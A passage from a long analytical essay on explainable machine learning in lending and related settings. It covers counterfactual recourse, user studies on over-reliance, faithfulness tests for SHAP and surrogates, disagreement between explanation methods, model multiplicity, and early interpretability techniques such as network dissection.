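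The lender has still made a choice, because d, not the model, determines whether 30 percentage points of utilisation are a smaller change than six years of waiting. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations liked counterfactuals because end users could understand them easily, but it was unclear what the search should optimise. Some methods return the nearest person in the training data who got the other decision, but an applicant may have no way of becoming more like that person.

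A healthcare organisation in the same study wanted to use counterfactuals to help people correct errors in their applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme. It let experts rule out impossible changes. Its engineers also averaged the distances between the original records and their counterfactuals to compare how robust different models were.

Recourse also depends on what the lender does after sending the explanation. If the lender retrains the model while the applicant is paying off the card, 50% may no longer be enough. The explanation would still have been true of the model used to refuse the loan, but the applicant would have followed it without getting the loan.

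### The business case

Masís's *A business case for interpretability* (Packt) gives four commercial reasons to explain models: better decisions, more trusted brands, ethics and profit. Dawe and Masood make a similar case, based on return on investment, reputation and morale.

The argument about better decisions is mostly about debugging. Masís imagines a self-driving car that mistakes snow for pavement and crashes. Engineers who know only what the car classified as road can't do much about it. If they learn that the model relied on the road's light colour, they can add pictures of winter roads to the training data or give the model live weather reports. If that fails, they can add a fail-safe that stops the car from acting on low-confidence decisions. People outside the team don't need to find the explanation convincing for any of these fixes to work.

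Masís also warns that accuracy makes people complacent. When a model is nearly always right, its owners have an illusion of control and stop looking for the cases it gets wrong. But companies use machine learning because they do not understand a problem well enough to write the rules themselves. An owner who sees no need to question the model is claiming to understand the problem completely, in which case the company might not have needed machine learning. Examining a model can also reveal outliers, which may be a source of revenue or "a liability waiting to happen".

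These are good reasons to explain a model, although the examples are hypothetical. Munn and Pitman describe a real case with the same pattern, in which pen marks misled an X-ray model.

The argument about brands concerns what a company can tell the public. Masís writes that interpretability should improve models' decisions, but "even when they fail, you can show that you tried". On this view, companies lose trust when they are unaccountable as well as when their models fail. In Masís's examples, companies would do more than keep some explanations on file, though a cynical manager could read the line as advice to do only that. Facebook would reduce offensive material even if it earned less, the makers of the policing software PredPol would look for less biased crime data, and Tesla would check its cars for vulnerability to attack even if this delayed deliveries.

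In each example the company makes an expensive repair, which gives the public a better reason for trust than the explanation does. Without the repair, the company can show only that it produced a chart, and an unfaithful chart would be equally good evidence of effort. An unfaithful chart would be much less useful to the engineers with the snow problem, because they would collect the wrong pictures and the car would still crash.

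Masís defends post hoc interpretation by pointing out that we often trust people's decisions without knowing how their brains made them, because we can ask for their reasons. Post hoc interpretation of a model is, in Packt's words, "a human explaining the reasoning on behalf of the model".

This difference weakens the comparison considerably. A manager can question a loan officer whose reasons sound odd, and discipline one who invented them. An analyst can explain a model's decision only through a method whose results depend on choices such as the comparison group. The analyst may also work for a bank that wants the applicant to accept the refusal. The explanation may be true, but a careful applicant would look for another source.

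On ethics, Masís worries about gaps in accountability. A police force can blame PredPol for sending officers to a neighbourhood, and PredPol's makers can blame the police reports they trained it on. Explanations can expose some of these problems before they do harm. The argument about profit follows from the other three, because better decisions and greater trust should bring in money, and scandals cost money. Masís gives no figures for any of these claims.

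### How practitioners use explanations

Practitioners have to read a model's explanations correctly before they can explain the model to anyone else. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company could do this. The researchers gave each participant deliberately damaged census data, a model trained on it and one of two explanation tools. One tool drew the curves of an additive model, and the other drew SHAP charts for boosted trees.

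Kaur and colleagues had changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people who earned over 50,000 dollars, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem. One participant saw the spike and couldn't explain it, but decided it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. One noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

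Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half of them saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the real charts. Overall, roughly two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant in a chart of a single prediction, and 55% did not understand them at all, although everyone had access to a tutorial.

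More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. Participants also read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, which supports the handbooks that recommend such models. The survey did not let people explore the data, so a team with a week to investigate might do better. But managers and auditors rely on data scientists like these to interpret the charts, and a data scientist who takes a chart at face value will pass the mistake on to people who are even less likely to notice it.

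Bhatt and colleagues found that most explanations never reached an outside audience. Of the eight selected uses they list, five were for engineers, three were for staff such as loan officers, and none was for the people affected by the decisions. Engineers mainly used explanations to debug models and check them before launch. Organisations hesitated to show explanations to end users because the explanations often disagreed with experts' judgement, took too long to compute or risked revealing private data. Executives sometimes promoted explainability for the sake of the company's AI principles, and it could become a formality.

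The emphasis in the handbooks is almost the reverse. But engineers did not always use explanations to investigate. Many organisations treated experts' intuition as the truth and tried to minimise any difference between it and the explanation. The company that worked with banks disliked LIME because its explanations did not match human intuition, which is a complaint about plausibility. A better objection is that LIME's explanations can vary with the random samples it uses, as other researchers had shown. The interviews may not represent companies today, because they are about seven years old and most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice.

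More recent interviews suggest that communication is still difficult. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten described problems explaining systems to people without technical knowledge. Seven complained that there was no standard approach, so they had to work out a new one for each project. They used SHAP and LIME with technical colleagues but had no comparable method for end users.

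Nine of the 14 participants also saw a conflict between explanation and security or privacy. One had worked on detecting fraudulent car insurance claims. A detailed account of why the system flagged a claim would help an honest customer contest the accusation, but it could also teach a dishonest one how to avoid detection. Habiba and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, so the counts indicate how common these problems are in this group, not in industry as a whole.

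### Do explanations improve decisions?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting a model's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* as rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that increases a loan officer's trust in a model will reduce under-reliance, but it may also increase over-reliance. To reduce both, the explanation has to help the officer tell good advice from bad.

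He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications each. Participants first decided alone, then could revise their decision after seeing advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, through a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots or a chatbot based on GPT-4. One of the scripted chatbots prompted participants to compare the explanations with the features they had used in their first decision.

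| Average result | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Chatbot with prompts | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Followed the model when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

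Every kind of explanation made people agree with the model more often, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People who had correctly disagreed with the model kept their answer more than half the time when they saw no explanation, but nearly always gave it up when they used the GPT-4 chatbot. The chatbot group also had the poorest understanding of which features mattered to the model, although they took about an hour to complete the experiment, compared with 22 minutes for those who saw only the advice. A newer, more fluent chatbot would not necessarily reduce the problem, since He and colleagues suspect that polished answers gave people an illusion of understanding.

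*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports another loan experiment, with 288 people. SHAP values did not significantly improve accuracy. Counterfactuals came closer but also missed the threshold Cau and Spano had set for the main test. A later analysis that accounted for whether the model was right did show a benefit. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP values, contrary to what the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study expected. The explanation people find clearest may therefore not be the one that helps them most. Most participants in both loan experiments were inexperienced, and trained loan officers might respond differently.

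Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them detect a model's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made participants more accurate by making them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone can reach 75% by always copying the model, so an employer could get the same improvement by ordering staff to obey it. That would defeat the purpose of having a loan officer review a model's decisions, which is to catch its mistakes.

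Several smaller results fit this pattern. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no AI experience who read text explanations switched to the system's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 73.3% when it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study with a small sample, found no improvement in accuracy after people saw an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong. Making explanations more persuasive does not seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of participants who saw only a prediction outperformed the AI, and fewer did so when they also read explanations designed to persuade.

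Explanations are better at changing how people feel than at improving how they perform. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added LLM-written text to explanatory charts and asked 128 people about the result. They trusted the system more and felt they understood it better, and this feeling of understanding accounted for nearly all the increase in trust. The experiment measured perceptions, so it supports Masís's prediction that explanations increase trust, but it doesn't show that the trust was justified. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) analysed 3,735 interactions between people and AI and found that explanations based on Shapley values consistently made analysts more confident but did not improve their performance.

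The best evidence that explanations help comes from *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration that updates itself as new experiments appear. The gain from using AI over working alone was larger in experiments where the AI provided an explanation. The association is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but these experiments may also differ from the rest in their tasks or participants. A comparison with people working alone also cannot show whether explanations improved people's judgement or made them more willing to copy a good model. The experiments by He and colleagues and by Mishra and colleagues can show this, because they compare people who received the same advice with and without an explanation.

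If a company wants its staff to catch a model's errors, these results are a reason to measure how often they do, with and without explanations. A survey of how much staff trust the model would not measure this, and could make over-reliance look like success.

### The A-level grades

Even a correct explanation does not guarantee that anyone will fix a bad decision. Hall, Curtis and Pandey close their chapter on explanation with a case that illustrates this, the British A-level scandal of 2020. The pandemic had prevented pupils from taking the exams that largely determine university places, so a model helped to decide their grades instead. The model was well documented, but O'Reilly describes the result as a nationwide incident.

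Anyone who wanted to know how the model worked could find out. Its documentation showed that the people responsible had tried, which could have supported Masís's defence. But a pupil with an unfair grade needed more than an account of how the model had produced it. The pupil also needed grounds to challenge the grade, which Huang and Grote call contestability, and someone with the power to change it. A counterfactual would have been little use, because by results day pupils could no longer change their school record.

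Masís writes that a human used to be accountable for such decisions and "now it's the algorithm". But the A-level case shows that if responsibility passes to a model, nobody has it, because a model cannot hear an appeal or correct its own decision. Hall, Curtis and Pandey list documentation and "actionable recourse for wrong decisions" among the applications of explanation that make AI systems more accountable. Documentation can help a pupil argue that a grade is wrong, but recourse also requires the exam authorities to appoint people who can overturn the grade, and those people must decide before universities fill their places.

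## How to check whether an explanation is true of the model

An appeal against a model's decision can easily fail if it is based on a false explanation. The engineers who built the model can test the explanation, but the person appealing usually can't. Hall and Gill most often advise engineers to compare the explanation with what experts already believe, but they also propose several experiments near the end of their report.

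### Agreement with expectations

Hall and Gill describe each technique in a table with an entry on trust. For LIME, Shapley values and several others, they write that trust depends on whether the most important features conform to "human domain knowledge and reasonable expectations".

An expert's agreement with an explanation is evidence that it is true of the model only if engineers have other evidence that the model works as experts expect, and they often want the explanation because they lack that evidence. An explanation that surprises the expert is more useful, because either the model, the explanation or the expert is wrong, and the engineers can try to find out which.

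### Hall and Gill's experiments

Researchers originally proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict a model's output from its inputs. Hall and Gill think studies with human participants are impractical for some commercial teams, so they suggest tests that engineers can run on their own.

The simplest test uses random data. An engineer generates features unrelated to the outcome, trains a model on them and explains its predictions. Hall and Gill expect no feature to receive a strong weight and no individual explanation to look compelling. Bordt and colleagues ran a similar test with breast cancer data. They trained one classifier to 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels, and the SHAP charts for the two were hard to tell apart.

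This may not be a failure of SHAP, though it looks like a serious one. A flexible model can memorise random labels only by using the features, and a faithful explanation should then give them weight. The test may mainly check whether the model has found a real pattern, which the engineer can do more easily by measuring its accuracy on new data.

The engineer can also generate data from a known rule, train a model on it and see whether the explanations recover the rule. Suppose risk depends on late payments but not on income under the rule. If the explanations give weight to income, the method may be wrong, or the model may have learned to use income because people with low incomes pay late more often. To tell which, the engineer can skip the training and apply the method to the rule itself, or to a model simple enough to read, such as the linear loan model, whose attributions anyone can work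 out by hand.

Another of Hall and Gill's tests starts from a simple model that the company already trusts, with established reason codes. The engineer adds features one by one, or makes the model more complex in steps, and checks when the reason codes diverge from the originals. This is a good way to catch programming mistakes, but it still compares the reason codes with expectations. If the complex model is more accurate because it captures a pattern that the simple one missed, its reason codes should change.

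To test stability, the engineer makes small changes to an applicant's record and checks that the explanation changes by no more than a preset limit. If an extra 10 dollars of income changes the main reason from late payments to card utilisation, the engineer should find out why. The explanation may still be faithful, because the extra income may have moved the applicant across a split in a decision tree. Passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a method that gave everyone the same explanation would also pass.

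Hall and Gill acknowledge that experiments on simulated data do not guarantee that a method is theoretically sound. These experiments are most useful when the engineer knows in advance what the model computes, because the engineer can then tell whether an explanation is wrong.

### A surrogate with a good fit

To check how closely a surrogate matches the original model, Hall and Gill recommend a measure such as R²:

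R² = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the original model's predictions)

A perfect match gives an R² of 1. Hall and Gill also advise splitting the data into several parts, called folds, and checking that a decision tree surrogate's error is low and stable across them.

A surrogate can pass both checks and still be badly wrong about a small group. Suppose a credit model's log-odds are the sum of two independent parts. The first has a variance of 1 across all applicants. The second adds 2 for the 1% of applicants with a past bankruptcy. The surrogate reproduces the first part perfectly but replaces the second with its average, adding 0.02 to everyone's score.

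- The variance of the jump is 2² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0396, which is also the surrogate's average squared error.
- The variance of the model's predictions is 1 + 0.0396 = 1.0396.
- R² is 1 − 0.0396 ÷ 1.0396, or about 0.96.
- For an applicant with a past bankruptcy, the error is 2 − 0.02 = 1.98.

An error of 1.98 in log-odds means that the surrogate underestimates this applicant's odds of default by a factor of about seven. In a dataset of 10,000 applicants, 100 would have a past bankruptcy. Each of five folds would contain about 20 of them, so the error would also look stable across folds. Many of these applicants would be refused credit because of the jump, and an analyst who relied on the surrogate would leave out this main reason when explaining the refusals to them.

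The other 9,900 applicants dominate the average, so it hides this problem. The engineer should also look at the largest errors and, separately, the errors for refused applicants. Hall and Gill suggest fitting a decision tree to a model's own errors to learn where it goes wrong. A tree fitted to the differences between the model and the surrogate would probably split first on bankruptcy, if the data included it. Even a perfect fit would not prove that the surrogate used the same features as the model, as Rudin's example of race and criminal history shows.

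### When two features carry the same information

SHAP values can be calculated exactly, with no fitting error, in more than one way. Suppose a model outputs the value of feature x₁ and ignores x₂, an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both features have an average of 0, and both equal 1 for a particular applicant. The applicant's output is therefore 1 above average, and SHAP divides this difference between the two features.

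To calculate SHAP values, the analyst needs an output for cases where only some features are known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two ways to get this output in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. In *interventional* SHAP, the analyst sets the known features to the applicant's values and fills in the others from the comparison data as if the features were unrelated. The hybrid records in the credit calculation were made this way. In *observational* SHAP, the analyst takes the model's average output among people who share the applicant's known values.

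| What the analyst knows | Interventional output | Observational output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |
| Attributions for x₁ and x₂ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The two versions differ only in the row for x₂ alone. Setting x₂ to 1 does not change the model's output, but learning that someone's x₂ is 1 reveals that their x₁ is 1 too. In the observational version, whichever feature comes first accounts for the whole gap, and each comes first in half the orders.

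Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Interventional SHAP measures how the model's output would change if someone changed an input. Observational SHAP measures how much an input reveals about the output, whether or not the model uses that input. Chen and colleagues call the first true to the model and the second true to the data, and argue that the choice should depend on the application. Only interventional SHAP guarantees that an unused feature receives zero. A refusal notice needs this version, since a lender that listed x₂ would be giving a factor its model never used.

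Chen and colleagues illustrated the difference with loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features using both versions of SHAP. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in rank order, and found that the predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution equals the change produced by replacing that feature with its average. The experiment also did not test whether real applicants could make these changes.

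Observational SHAP did better in an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then trained a type of linear model that tends to use only a few features from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had not used.

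This was a version of Hall and Gill's test with a known rule, and the method less true to the model did better. A biologist looking for genes to investigate would want this result, but an engineer who used the same test to choose a method for refusal notices would choose the wrong one.

Observational SHAP can also help an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Observational SHAP gave some importance to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlates with features the model did use. An auditor could use the same method to look for signs that a lender's model depends indirectly on ethnicity, even if the lender had removed ethnicity from the data.

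The interventional version has its own weakness. To find the output for x₂ alone, the analyst has to consider a person with x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0, although no such person exists. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows how such combinations can make a model extrapolate into regions with little or no training data.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal for every real person. A model that outputs x₁ and one that computes 11x₁ − 10x₂ then give identical results, so no test on real data could distinguish them. Interventional SHAP also uses inputs where the features differ. This makes no difference to the first model, which ignores x₂, but the second model's attributions are (11, −10). An applicant would learn that one feature had counted heavily against them and an identical feature heavily in their favour, which is true of the formula but useless as an explanation. Observational SHAP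 gives (0.5, 0.5) for both models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions a source of controversy.

### When methods disagree

Analysts who doubt one method often try another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The interviewees worried less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and in which direction each one pushed the prediction. One had seen bankruptcy contribute to a loan refusal in one explanation and count against refusal in another.

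Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures of agreement, which the linear loan model can illustrate. A gradient method gives the model's slope for each feature, which is how much the log-odds change when that feature rises by one unit. The SHAP contributions are the ones given earlier, with all applicants as the comparison group.

| Feature | Slope | Rank by slope | SHAP contribution | Rank by SHAP |
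|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation (%) | 0.02 | 3 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Late payments | 0.8 | 1 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Account age (years) | −0.1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |

There are three features, so both methods list the same top three and *feature agreement* is 3/3. *Rank agreement* is 1/3 because only account age has the same position in both lists. *Sign agreement* is 2/3 because the methods give account age opposite signs, since an extra year lowers the risk while this applicant's short history raised it. *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign, and it is zero because no feature has both.

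Yet both explanations are exactly right about a model with three visible weights. The slopes show how much one more unit of each feature would change the model's output, and the contributions show how much each feature accounts for the difference between the applicant's output and the average. The ranking by slope also depends on the units. If the lender recorded utilisation as a fraction instead of a percentage, the slope for utilisation would be 2 and it would rank first.

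Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on real datasets. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and they tended to disagree at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. On images, LIME and SHAP mostly agreed about which large regions mattered, but the pixel rankings from two gradient methods had a correlation of only 0.001.

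Whether two methods agree or disagree does not prove whether either one is faithful to the model. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed in these tests, but SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, so it is hardly an independent check.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting charts to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the answers cited a method's theory or how recently it had been published, and 32% cited how well the chart matched intuition. One participant noticed that a chart gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If that chart was faithful to the model, it was the one an investigator most needed to see. Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict,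 and only two proposed measuring how well the explanations matched the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes another approach, training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This may produce a simpler model that is easier to explain. But a company that trains for agreement can no longer treat that agreement as independent evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

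Researchers have not settled on a better test. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar about evaluating explanations, where Timo Speith presented a review of 160 publications. They contained nearly 250 proposed properties for judging explainable systems, but many overlapped or were the same property under different names. Even "faithful" has several meanings. Peter Clark, another speaker, used it for an explanation whose facts and inferences the model accepts when asked about them, even if the explanation does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg would call such an explanation plausible.

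Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both how well people think they understand a system and how well they actually understand it. Comparing the two would reveal false confidence. But people can accurately predict what a model will do without knowing how it does it, so a company that wants to test faithfulness has to say which fact about the model the explanation is meant to convey.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

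People often want to know how a model behaves near a particular case. An applicant whose notice lists card utilisation will probably assume that reducing it would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from SHAP and similar methods do not, in general, support this conclusion.

The theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the whole gap, as Shapley's axioms require. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the case being explained.

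Suppose a user relies on the attribution alone to decide whether a small rise in a feature would raise or lower the risk. Let *sensitivity* be the user's worst success rate among models in which the risk rises, and *specificity* the worst success rate among models in which it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so the user cannot do better than guessing across all the models that the theorem covers.

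A complete attribution depends on how the model behaves far from the applicant. Suppose two models use only card utilisation, and an applicant at 80% is compared with someone at 40%. In model A, the log-odds rise steadily from 0 at 40% to 0.8 at 80%. In model B, they rise from 0 at 40% to 1.0 at 70%, then fall to 0.8 at 80%. Utilisation gets an attribution of 0.8 in both models. But if the applicant reduces utilisation to 75%, the log-odds fall to 0.7 in model A and rise to 0.9 in model B.

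The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which include neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models. A monotonic constraint would also rule out model B, but the applicant could then tell from the constraint which direction helps, and the attribution would add nothing on that point.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could be used to tell which way to change a feature to raise the model's output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, where the models may have been simpler, but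 no method did well on images.

The attributions in a refusal notice can still be true. They divide up the gap in score between an applicant and a comparison group, and that task requires completeness. But it is a mistake to read them as advice. A lender that wants to offer recourse should instead run the model on altered copies of the applicant's record and see how the output changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general, since anyone who can run the model can query it repeatedly. They show how many queries are enough if the model's output cannot change faster than some known rate. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and the engineer wants to know whether it changes by more than 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. Their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such a change with five random queries, and no false alarms.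 The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together. They estimate about 20,000 queries for ten pixels where a watermark might appear.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

So far the model has been fixed, but a lender also chooses which model to use. Hall and Gill picture the errors of a linear model as a bowl with one lowest point. Retraining it on slightly different data leads to nearly the same weights and explanations. The errors of a complex model are more like a landscape with many valleys of similar depth. Training can end in any valley, and each corresponds to an accurate model with its own explanations. Leo Breiman called this the multiplicity of good models.

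Hall and Gill suggest that Shapley values offer some protection because they often account for changes across many similar models. This is doubtful, at least for the calculation that lenders use, which varies the applicant's record and leaves the model fixed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets (*The Attribution Impossibility*, 2026). Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. If a lender trained it 20 times with different random starting points, each feature could rank first about half the time.

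Caraker and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose two accurate models rank income and the debt ratio in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to match each model's order, a stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking, as they define it, has to put one feature ahead of the other. No ranking can meet all three requirements. Their solution is to average SHAP values over at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1%, and to report a tie when the features are interchangeable.

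The average suits an analyst who wants to know which features predict default. A refusal notice has to describe the model the lender used, so stability is the requirement to give up there. The reason in the notice may still be true even if it depends on a random starting point, although that dependence is uncomfortable and Caraker and colleagues treat it as a serious problem.

Hall and Gill see the large number of possible models as an opportunity, because a company may find one with the "desired accuracy, explanation, and fairness characteristics". Much of this selection is legitimate design. They recommend choosing the model with the smallest differences in outcomes between demographic groups, which they consider probably the most conservative way to deal with bias. A lender that follows this advice changes who gets a loan. Preferring a monotonic model may also change how the lender treats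 some applicants, and the lender can defend that change.

Choosing a model for the explanation it gives is harder to defend if the decisions stay the same. Suppose applicants' incomes are so closely correlated with the average incomes of their neighbourhoods that two models, each using one of these features, refuse the same people. The lender would rather write "income" than "neighbourhood" in its refusal notices, so it picks the model that uses income. Checking the notices' faithfulness would reveal nothing wrong, because they accurately describe a model that the lender chose for its explanation.

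Even this choice could be reasonable, because the model that uses income would treat a high earner who moved to a poor area more sensibly. The lender can test that claim by finding or simulating such people. If it cannot show a difference in accuracy, fairness or behaviour, it has only chosen a convenient explanation. As with the comparison group, the lender could make its choice easier to defend by setting the criteria in advance. It could also record how often the rejected models would have given applicants different reasons.

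Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom a company has to choose its explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP charts could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On the German credit data, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations under a single model. For one person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. On the breast cancer data, the linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while the random forest had none. The two models had similar accuracy, so a company could decide whether a simple counterfactual existed by choosing between them.

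The company also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data, and each choice may look too ordinary for a judge or regulator to object to. Researchers have shown that companies can deliberately make explanations misleading.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner who can query the model should ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. For example, the examiner could compare approval rates between groups using independently chosen data. This is good advice for an examiner who has reason to distrust the company. An engineer inside the company can still use attributions to decide which of several hundred features to test first, because a wrong suggestion leads to only a few extra queries.

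## Finding out what a model computes

An engineer who uses attributions to decide which features to test is already investigating the model. The handbooks teach some of this work, mostly using a model's inputs, outputs and errors. A 2026 Packt book goes further and teaches readers to change the numbers inside a language model while it runs.

### Errors in a credit card model

Hall and Gill call their credit card model "explainable, but not trustworthy". They found its fault, a heavy reliance on the latest repayment status (PAY_0), by combining Shapley values with *residuals*, the actual outcomes minus the predictions. If default counts as 1 and payment as 0, a customer who pays despite a predicted risk of 0.7 has a residual of −0.7, and one who defaults despite a predicted risk of 0.1 has a residual of 0.9. The large residuals were negative for customers who had recently paid late and positive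 for those who had paid on time.

The attributions are good evidence that the predictions depend on PAY_0, and the residuals identify the customers the model gets wrong. Together they give reason to suspect that the model relies too much on PAY_0, but they don't prove it. Suppose 70% of customers with a recent late payment default, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the 30% who pay. The best possible model would give the whole group a risk of 0.7, and everyone who paid would have a residual of −0.7. The engineer would see large negative residuals even though the model was using PAY_0 correctly.

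The engineer could settle the question by training a second model that depends less on PAY_0 and comparing the two on new customers. If the second model makes fewer errors, the original relied on PAY_0 too much, and if it makes more, the engineer probably needs better data. The team whose X-ray model relied on pen marks ran a similar test when it retrained the model without them.

Hall and Gill also teach *sensitivity analysis*, in which an engineer deliberately changes a model's input data and checks the predictions. They consider it perhaps the most important way to validate and debug a machine learning model. The engineer might enter a negative income, push a value 10% to 20% beyond anything likely to occur, or run the model on random records. Another technique is to plot how one person's prediction changes as a single feature varies, and compare this curve with the average for everyone.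 If the curves diverge, another feature may be altering that feature's effect. Hall and Gill demonstrate this on simulated data with known interactions, so readers can check that the method finds them.

Such experiments can show a lot about which output a model gives for each input, but not about the steps in between. An engineer may not need those steps for a credit model with 20 features. But in an image classifier, each feature is a pixel, and a list of influential pixels doesn't show what the network detected in them.

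### Matching units to concepts

The third part of Thampi's book is about the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Chapter 6 covers *network dissection*, a method for testing whether individual units in an image network correspond to concepts that people recognise. The table of contents divides the method into concept definition, network probing and quantifying alignment.

The researcher starts with images in which people have outlined concepts such as dogs or wheels, runs the trained network on them, and records where each unit responds strongly. Alignment is the area where the unit's strong response and the outlined concept overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. If a unit responds strongly to 100 pixels, people have marked 120 pixels as "dog", and 60 pixels are in both sets, the alignment is 60 ÷ (100 + 120 − 60), or 0.375. The researcher calculates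 this over the whole collection of images and labels the unit with the concept it matches best, if the match is good enough. Thampi calls such units concept detectors in the book's table of contents.

A good match shows that a unit's activity follows the presence of dogs, but later layers might ignore that unit, so the match doesn't show that the network uses it to recognise dogs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that concept-based methods typically support claims about correlation, but can support causal claims if the researcher also intervenes, for instance by switching the unit off.

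The researcher can also find only the concepts someone thought to label. If the list had not included pen marks, a researcher dissecting the misled X-ray model would not have identified the unit that detected them. A label may be incomplete, since many units respond to several unrelated things. Thampi's chapter ends with a section on the method's limitations.

### Cohen's fifty projects

Packt's *50 ML Projects To Understand LLMs* teaches readers to intervene in language models. Its author, Cohen, is a neuroscientist at Radboud University Medical Center who studies the dynamics of brain circuits. The paperback, published in May 2026, has Python projects with full solutions, and readers are meant to learn how the models work by running the experiments. Packt recommends the book to data scientists, machine learning engineers and researchers, much the same readers as for its books on explainable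 AI, but doesn't mention customers, auditors or regulators in the description.

A language model divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. The numbers it computes at each layer are its *activations*. Components called *attention heads* move information between tokens, and others process each token separately. Finally, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. The book covers several ways of examining this process:

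- In *ablation*, the researcher sets a component's activations to zero, or to their average, and observes what the model can no longer do.
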